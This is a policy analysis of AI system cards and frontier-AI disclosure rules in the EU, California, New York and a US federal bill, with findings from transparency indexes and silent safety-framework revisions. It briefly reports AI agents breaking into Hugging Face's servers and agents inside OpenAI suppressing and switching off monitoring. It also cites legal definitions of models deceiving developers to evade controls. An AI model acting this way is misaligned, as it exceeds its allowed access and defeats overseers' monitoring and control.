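System cards are written for people to read. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) argues that the lack of a common structure and format confuses organisations trying to compare products, and that companies should move towards cards that software can process. The five authors work at Red Hat, a software company, and their proposal borrows from how the software industry tracks security flaws. Each publicly known flaw gets a CVE number, so people can refer to it without describing it again.

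Their "Hazard-Aware System Card" would add a similar number, an AI Safety Hazard ID, for safety problems that are not ordinary security flaws. If a chatbot gave dangerous dosage advice when a question was worded in a certain way, the problem would get an ID, and the card would record when the developer fixed it. A hospital's software could then check whether the hospital's version of the chatbot has the fix.

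This would work well for separate, fixable flaws and would keep the card current after release. It is a poor fit for the main subject of a frontier system card. A model's general ability to help with a cyberattack is not a single flaw that a particular version fixes, and two companies could still measure it differently.

Even a clear technical document may be useless to officials. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, by Brooks, Huang and Mace, proposes a short, plain-language card with at least six parts: the model's purpose, the sources of its data, its performance before and after release, its known limits and biases, its likely effects on society, and how it compares with similar models from other countries. NIST would write a template and federal agencies would adapt it. Companies would take part voluntarily, though an agency could require a card from those that want to do business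 with it.

Brooks and her co-authors rewrite part of Meta's card for Llama 3.1 as an example. The new version is much easier to follow, but it omits the original's figures of about 15 trillion tokens of training data and more than 25 million synthetic examples. An official comparing two models might want those numbers more than an explanation of how a language model works.

Their other example is a model card that omitted known problems with the training data. In 2023 a researcher found child sexual abuse material in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. One model trained on LAION data had more than a million downloads in September 2024. Its card warned of disturbing content but mentioned neither the abuse material nor the study that found it. It also left out that LAION's content filter had correctly tagged only four of twelve harmful samples when LAION checked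 it on 3,000 samples. A required field for known problems in the data might have helped here, though plain language would not have.

The policy card is weak on defined terms and common measures. Brooks and colleagues wanted it to use the vocabulary of President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. And if each agency adapts the template, a developer could end up completing several cards that officials cannot compare.

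### The EU's documentation form

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, with exceptions for some open-source models. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is one way to meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines has the same legal duties and must show another way that it meets them.

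The Code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form with eight parts. The company fills in one form for each model, but different recipients are entitled to different fields.

| Part of the form | Companies that build products on the model | AI Office and national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider, model name, release dates, any earlier model it derives from | The same, plus a way to confirm that a copy is authentic |
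| Model properties | Architecture, size, types of input and output | The same, plus the main design choices and the reasons for them |
| Distribution and licences | Where the model is available and on what terms | The same |
| Use | Intended uses, acceptable use policy, technical requirements for integration | Intended uses and acceptable use policy |
| Training process | Nothing | Methods, main decisions and the reasons for them |
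| Data | Types of data, where they came from and how the company prepared them | The same, plus the amount, how the company obtained the data, and checks for bias and unsuitable material |
| Computing power | Nothing | Training time and number of operations |
| Energy | Nothing | Energy used in training, and a measure of the computing needed to run the model |

A business building on the model should normally get its part of the form within 14 days of asking. Authorities must also ask, giving a legal basis and a purpose. The developer keeps each version for ten years, so an investigator can see what it recorded at the time.

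The form has separate fields for the amount of training data and how the company obtained it. This fills one of the largest gaps in system cards, which give little detail about training data. But the public has no right to see the form. The Act separately requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the AI Office, with much less detail than authorities can obtain.

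### The EU's model report

The most capable models come under a further chapter of the Code, on safety and security. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Before releasing such a model in the EU, a signatory sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. This is close to a system card written for a regulator, and it covers:

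- what the model can do and how the company intends it to behave
- why the company considers the risk acceptable, with its margin of safety and the conditions under which that reasoning would fail
- how it identified, tested for and reduced serious risks, with results
- reports by outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test

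The samples and the conditions supply the kind of detail that Reed and colleagues found missing from all three published reports they graded. Random selection matters because a company choosing its own examples could pick five in which the model refused.

The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless a national security law requires them. A company can send the full version up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim report by release. For its most capable models it must also update the report at least every six months. The company has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so most of this detail does not become public.

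Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The legal duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

For the first year the AI Office could not fine anyone. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can therefore be fined for a late or empty form, but only if the AI Office asks to see it.

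### What California requires at release

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. The legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all reported consistently or fully enough (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

A developer's duties under California's law depend on its training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold, so a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations could need a report under EU law but not under California's. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

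When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with seven items:

1. its website
2. a way for people to contact it
3. the release date
4. the languages the model supports
5. the kinds of output it produces
6. its intended uses
7. any general restrictions on use

The disclosures above would fit on half a page. SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. The law sets no minimum length or level of detail for these summaries, and a company can put everything in a system card instead of a separate report.

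Because the law accepts system cards, companies do not have to publish the same information twice. But this also leaves the layout to the companies, so a reader may have to search a document of more than 200 pages for the facts the law requires.

SB 53 affects the framework itself more. Companies promised to publish a framework under the Seoul commitments of 2024. The California law requires large developers to publish one covering ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside testing, the security of unreleased models and internal use. Developers must also follow their frameworks, so a company that breaks its own published promise can now face a penalty, even if no other law required the promise.

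But the company still writes the framework. It can set a high threshold, or one so vague that nobody can show a breach. It can also legally drop a promise it finds inconvenient by changing the document, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The report is due by the time a developer deploys the model, which includes giving it to any third party for use but excludes access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating it. This definition could matter for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google offered to selected cyber defenders without listing a model card. If Carbon is above the computing threshold and the defenders were mainly using it to protect their own systems, a report was due by the day they first had access. Google may have published the required items elsewhere, or could argue that its partners were mainly evaluating the model.

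### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments brought it close to SB 53. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same size thresholds, transparency report contents and option to use a system card as SB 53.

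A small difference in wording between the California and New York laws could matter. California requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. A company with a single national framework would have to meet New York's standard.

New York also created an office, DIGIT, within its Department of Financial Services to receive the documents. Large developers have to file a disclosure statement listing their business names, addresses, major owners and three contact people, and renew it at least every two years. They also share the cost of running the office. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations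 and capital, will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks.

New York's DIGIT has its own funding and outside experts, so it should be able to judge whether a framework has substance. California has no equivalent office. Its reports on incidents and internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes.

California protects employees who report problems. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees who work on serious safety risks, and no frontier developer may punish these employees for telling the Attorney General about a substantial danger or a breach of SB 53. New York's act has no such section. These protections are valuable in a disclosure law because an employee may be the only person who knows that a published statement is false.

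### Confidential reports on internal use

Both states require large developers to submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are confidential and exempt from disclosure under both states' public records laws.

Companies normally submit a summary every three months. In California, a company can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while in New York the office has to agree to it. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, current guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter, so a summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

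The phrase "any assessment" limits what the states will learn, because neither law sets how often a company must assess its internal models or what it must test. The company's framework has to cover the subject, so a developer with a more demanding framework will have more to report. The states receive a summary, and the same provision gives them no right to the underlying test results or the model.

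A summary can also leave out important doubts. If a summary included only the public wording of Anthropic's August estimate of how much its research had sped up, a state official reading it would not know to ask about the less reassuring private version.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT share reports with other government bodies, and the shared reports remain exempt from public records requests. Sharing would help smaller states that could not build an office of their own, but each new recipient increases the chance of a leak.

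### Incidents and deadlines

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to bring out that behaviour

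A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escaping control.

| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred or has good reason to believe it did | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
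| Most urgent cases | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same 24 hours | 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in urgent cases | DIGIT; police or another suitable authority in urgent cases | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| First public summary | From January 2027, anonymised | From January 2028, anonymised | None required for each incident |

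When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a company has good reason by noon on 1 March to believe that a reportable incident has occurred, and confirms it on 10 March. New York's deadline is noon on 4 March. California's is 16 March, or 25 March if "discovering" an incident means confirming it. New York's wording leaves companies little to gain from investigating slowly.

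The narrow definition is a more serious problem than the deadline. There is no sign that anyone was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, or that the damage came near $1 billion. The incident would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get past its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. So one of the year's best-known AI safety failures may not have been reportable under the main American law on the subject.

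A later case fits the definition better. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether this involved deception and enough added risk to meet the definition. If it filed a report, the public could not request a copy.

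The annual summaries will not fill this gap, because they combine incidents and remove companies' names. They should at least show how many reports California received. A very low number after a year like 2026 would suggest that the definition is too narrow, that companies interpret it narrowly, or both.

### Redactions and false statements

Both state laws allow companies to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Companies must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

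These rules are better than the usual practice, in which readers often do not know that anything is missing. But they only require a company to describe what it removes from a document. A company that never wrote a passage has nothing to describe, so a short, vague system card could have no redactions.

Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's claim that its research had not yet sped up "by a factor of 2" would be difficult to challenge under this rule, since its private estimate was below two. A company's report of a test it had never run would be much easier to challenge.

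### Penalties and enforcement so far

California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A company counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large company's annual revenue. New York can separately charge $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, or about $365,000 for a full year.

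The penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must publish the seven items and report incidents, but neither state can fine it under those clauses for failing to do so.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and accepted that its wording had been ambiguous. The dispute shows that the duty to follow a framework is useful because outsiders can compare a release with the company's promises, but also that ambiguous wording can protect the company.

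California's most important case against an AI developer appears to rest on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

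California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and does not mention SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

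Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the disputed practices, which could cost the company far more than $1 million. He called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents and argued that a lack of transparency had hidden the full extent of OpenAI's violations. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

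That response points to a risk of voluntary disclosure. Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including the October disclosure about monitoring. Another developer's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to publish only what the law requires. A legal minimum that covered such incidents would weaken the incentive to stay silent, because silence would itself be a violation.

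New York cannot enforce its law until January, but its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits of whether companies comply. Neither of the other two states has this check.

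### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

No federal law requires a system card. The closest proposal is H.R. 8094, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced on 26 March 2026 with support from both parties. The bill would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a year to write disclosure rules in consultation with NIST and others.

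The bill would cover a company that offers a foundation model meeting any one of four conditions:

- a high level of performance at tasks that could seriously threaten security, public health, civil rights or similar interests
- more than 10 million monthly users
- more than 10 million monthly downloads
- more than 10^26 operations in training

A popular but fairly weak model could therefore qualify, even though neither state law would cover it. Fully open-source models would be exempt, regardless of how capable they were.

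Developers would have to disclose the sources, size and composition of their training data, how they collected it, and whether they keep what users type. They would also have to describe the model's purpose, limits, past changes, languages and computing power, and how they monitor and respond to incidents. They would report test results on twelve sensitive subjects, including medicine, weapons, elections, hiring and information about children.

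This list is closer to the original model card than California's is, since SB 53 does not cover training data or whether a model works equally well for everyone. But H.R. 8094 would not require prompt reports of individual incidents, and it would cover only models that a company provides to others, not those used only internally.

The format would also be new. Each company would publish a version for ordinary readers on its own website, and an FTC site would carry substantially similar information in machine-readable form. Researchers could then compare every covered model without searching each company's documents. The FTC would also have to let companies use a system card to satisfy some or all of the rules. If it accepted system cards in any layout, the central site might be the only part of the scheme that made comparison easier.

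H.R. 8094 would let companies redact details to protect security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law, but it does not list trade secrets as a ground for redaction. This omission would be a large change from the state laws, under which the make-up of a training dataset is an obvious candidate for redaction. It would also expose developers to more copyright claims, which ConductAtlas, a site that tracks AI companies' policies, lists among the objections to the bill.

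Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, raised another objection, telling reporters that companies may like a federal standard but still distrust the FTC's way of writing one. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that companies had asked for one federal guideline in place of several state ones. The bill's supporters include Americans for Responsible Innovation and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), one of its sponsors.

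If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the FTC took its full year to issue the rules, they would not apply until 31 March 2028, 90 days after their publication. The bill had not received a committee vote when ConductAtlas reviewed it. Later bills in 2026 would go further by creating a federal regulator for frontier AI.

### How much is now compulsory

| Scheme | Fixed fields | Defined terms | Common measures | Fixed timing | Named recipient |
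|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD questionnaire | Yes | Partly | No | Yearly, but voluntary | The public, through the OECD |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | No | Partly | No | No | Three groups of readers |
| NIST and ISO standards | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hazard-aware system card (proposed) | Yes | Yes, for hazards | No | Updated as flaws appear | Customers and users |
| Policy card (proposed) | Six, which agencies can adapt | Partly | No | No | Government officials |
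| EU documentation form | Yes | Yes | Partly, for computing and energy | Ready at release, sent on request | Authorities and companies building on the model |
| EU model report | Yes, but broad | Yes | No | By release, with later updates | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Yes, but brief | Yes | No | At release, quarterly, and 15 days for incidents | The public and the Office of Emergency Services |
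| New York RAISE Act | Yes, but brief | Yes | No | At release, quarterly, and 72 hours for incidents | The public and DIGIT |
| H.R. 8094 (proposed) | Yes | Left largely to the FTC | Partly, through standard benchmarks | Left to the FTC | The public and the FTC |

The laws have had the most effect on when developers disclose safety information and to whom. A large developer can no longer release a frontier model in California and publish its safety summary months later, and a state office should now receive reports on risks from internal use every quarter. Until 2026, companies set their own policies on both.

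Disclosure laws have done almost nothing to establish common measures of risk. No law specifies which biology or cyber tests companies must run, and there is good reason for caution, because a test fixed in a statute would soon be too easy for new models. A regulator could update a list of tests more quickly than a legislature, as the FTC might under H.R. 8094. Until someone sets common tests, two companies can comply fully and still report results that nobody can compare.

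The required content is also much thinner than what developers now publish. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI, found only partial or vague agreement, and called the law foundational but limited. Anthropic's system card would probably still satisfy SB 53 without its chapters on model welfare, most of its capability scores and much of its alignment testing. The act encourages disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practice but does not require them. If competition or lawsuits made companies more secretive, the law would still require them to publish something, but a card of a few pages would be enough.

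## How complete and reliable published disclosures are

Because the laws require so little detail, the public still depends mostly on what companies choose to publish. Researchers have assessed these disclosures by scoring companies against lists of questions, counting the subjects that model cards cover, and comparing successive versions of safety frameworks. They have found large gaps, especially in information about training data and harm after release. Companies also sometimes publish model cards late or change their frameworks without saying so.

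### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest-running measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. A foundation model is a large model that can serve as the basis for many products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, labour and computing power used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

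Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company then saw its draft scores and could correct them or add information. These changes raised the average score by almost 10 points, so a company's final score depends partly on how much effort it puts into responding.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to other businesses, which have a reason to ask questions because their own products may fail if the model does. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each.

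Companies were most open about how people may use their models and least open about how they built them. On average they earned 49% of the points for use, 46% for the model and only 27% for data, labour and computing. Their reporting of tests was also uneven:

| Disclosure | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Names of outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
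| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Missing information about the overlap between test questions and training data makes all the other scores harder to trust. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but 30 of the questions were in its training data and it had memorised the answers. It got 50 of the 70 new questions right, or 71%. Outsiders cannot make this correction because they do not have the training data.

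Google said in its response to the index that figures for computing power and model size, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods. IBM earned all 34 points for data, labour and computing, so companies can disclose this information. But IBM said its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has more to lose by revealing how it was built.

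The scores also do not measure safety. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of those 34 points, but they met 60% of the indicators on risks and 80% of those on safeguards. Readers interested mainly in dangerous capabilities would learn more from the risk and safeguard results than from the totals.

### Whether transparency fell in 2025

The index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Much of the 17-point fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Five companies left the index after 2024, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

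| Companies | 2024 average | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| All those scored that year | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | About 55 | 49 |

The nine companies scored in both years therefore fell by about 6 points, not 17. Even this smaller figure is hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the researchers altered, split or merged older indicators to make the rest. Some became harder to satisfy, so a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point for a loose description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

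Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that the share of companies agreeing to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. The researchers wrote the initial reports for six companies from public information. Those six had an average score of 25, compared with 54 for the seven that wrote their own. Companies that decline to take part may be more secretive anyway, but they also miss the chance to disclose facts that outsiders could not have found.

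Mistral's score fell 37 points, the most of any company. Mistral had written its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship model had changed from one that anyone could download to one that the company kept on its own servers.

The best evidence of a real decline in disclosure comes from facts that companies once disclosed but later withheld. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta, whose score fell 29 points, published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. OpenAI's score fell 14 points, and its o3 system card contained much less about how the company enforces its usage rules than the GPT-4 card did. Stricter questions cannot explain these cases, but there are too few cases to show how large the decline was.

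The transparency index does not appear to have a 2026 edition. The paper Wan and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 is the same study. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also says that transparency declined in 2025, but it seems to be repeating that study's result, not confirming it independently. The scores describe the companies' flagship models of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and o3, and most of the disclosure laws took effect later.

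### What automated scoring finds in model cards

Scoring 13 companies took the Stanford team a year. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) tried a much faster method, starting with documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They found 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information, so readers may have trouble finding the same information in two cards.

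More than 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, its test results and the computing power it needs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, about 60% mentioned bias, and about 60% mentioned uses the model was not meant for. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, appeared in about 20%. Mamirov and colleagues write that safety-critical subjects often appeared in fewer than half of the cards, but in their figures this was true only of interpretability. The more serious problem was that many cards raised a safety subject without giving any details. Most of the cards also describe smaller models, so the percentages are weak evidence about frontier system cards.

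The researchers then scored 50 models automatically, at a total cost of less than $3. A search tool gathered public documents on each subject, and three language models labelled the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent" by majority vote. Safety evaluation counted for 25% of the score and critical risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, for another 20%.

Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest losses were on deceptive behaviour (148 points), hallucination, or making up facts (124), and child safety (116). Each subject was worth 4 points per model, or 200 across the 50 models, so documentation on deception earned only about a quarter of the available credit.

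At that price, anyone could repeat the scoring after every release. But a search tool can miss a document, and three language models may make the same mistake. Wan and colleagues tested an AI agent on the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, for each company, the agent missed information that people had found on 8 indicators and found information that people had missed on 13. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, which an expert had to remove. Some of the information that researchers record as missing, by either method, is probably published but hard to find.

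### Grades for information sharing

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index uses expert judgement instead of a points system. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent a survey to fill the gaps. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, including information sharing.

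| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 | Change from 2024 | Information-sharing grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | B+ |
| Google | 41 | −6 | B− |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | B− |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | D− |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | D |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | D− |
| xAI | 14 | New | D |

The ninth company, the Chinese developer Z.ai, received a D. The experts graded each of the three leading companies higher on information sharing than on any other area. Overall, Anthropic received only a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

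The information-sharing grade covers more than disclosure. Its ten indicators include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and whether it reports serious incidents. Others are whether it signed the EU code of practice, endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and answered the institute's own survey, and how it engages with proposed safety regulation. A company that discloses a great deal could therefore still lose marks for its policy positions. Each expert could weight the indicators differently, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

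Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, published a report that concentrates on what happens after a model is released, which neither index does. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) uses more than 150 documents from 13 organisations. According to *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya wrote the transparency report and divided its subject into 19 activities under four headings: how people use models, research on effects on society, incidents and misuse, and feedback from users.

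They found that the public knows more than ever about what people use AI for and how it might affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but the extent of most other misuse is unknown. The leading organisations had made moderate progress in disclosing incidents since 2025, and the others had made limited progress. These ratings describe improvement, not the amount disclosed, so an organisation that was already open could show little progress.

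Partnership on AI also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information into private channels. It does not measure how much companies now share privately, but CAISI's silence and the states' confidential reports on internal models support the warning. All these scorecards rely mainly on public documents, so a company that moved a disclosure from its website to a regulator would look less transparent, even if it gave the regulator more information than it had published and the regulator could act on it.

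### Late and missing cards

A scorecard is a picture of one moment and may not show that a company published a document weeks after people began using the model. In 2025 three leading developers released models without a card:

| Model | Released | Card | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | The March version was experimental |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
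| xAI, Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | None when a journalist asked |

Google's delay led British lawmakers to question whether the company had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Calling a model "experimental" is a weak excuse for the delay when the public can already use it, because the label does not remove any dangerous capabilities.

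OpenAI's explanation was more reasonable. The White House commitments covered only models more powerful than earlier ones, and a full system card for every minor model would take a lot of work. But OpenAI itself decided what counted as a frontier model.

xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a card for Grok 4 existed, according to Today Headline's *Elon Musk's xAI's newest model, Grok 4, is missing a key safety*, a copy of Fortune's article. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". If Hendrycks was right, the missing card reflected a failure to publish and not a failure to test, but nobody outside xAI could tell how good the tests were.

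A similar dispute arose in 2026 over an updated version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by modelrepublic, reports that Google released the update on 12 February. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further tests confirming that it was safe to launch.

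The two answers are compatible, but the second would have been more useful if it had included results. Companies will probably often have to decide whether a mode that allows extra reasoning makes a model "substantially modified" under California's law, since it can make the model much more capable.

Missing safety results are much more common in China. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that particular model, and only nine had one by launch. The count includes minor releases and years when few companies anywhere published such results. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% does not show how large the gap between the two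 countries is.

### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

Safety frameworks also change after publication, and readers may not notice. In *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu collected every available public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result.

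Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation of the revision, such as a change log or blog post, would learn of each change. Companies had explained eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They announced 140 of these clearly. For another 134 they mentioned the general subject without making clear what had changed, and they did not identify the remaining 118 at all. This gives two rates of silent revision:

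Strict: (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

Lenient: 118 / 392 = 30%

The lenient rate better measures changes that a careful reader would have had no warning of. The strict rate also includes changes that such a reader could find by comparing the relevant parts of the two versions.

Some of the changes were important. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing. In the next version, it reduced this to an optional clause on outside evaluation and did not list the change among the twelve items in its change log. Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. Meta, by contrast, openly stated that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

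Companies replaced nine files without giving them a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but in one of them, in March 2025, Meta narrowed its framework's scope to exclude models that merely matched the most advanced ones. xAI gave no explanation for any of its four revisions. In June 2026 it dropped a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a test and still be released.

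Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. This percentage excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. When those are included, weaker commitments make up just under half of all material changes. Many frameworks also grew longer, so the 75% figure does not show that the frameworks as a whole became much weaker. Counting also gives a minor procedural promise the same weight as a promise to pause development.

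Under a strict definition, Zhu found that companies were silent about 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. Under a lenient definition, the figures were about 33% and 30%, which is not a meaningful difference. Companies seem to have described weakened commitments more vaguely than strengthened ones, but they were hardly more likely to omit them altogether.

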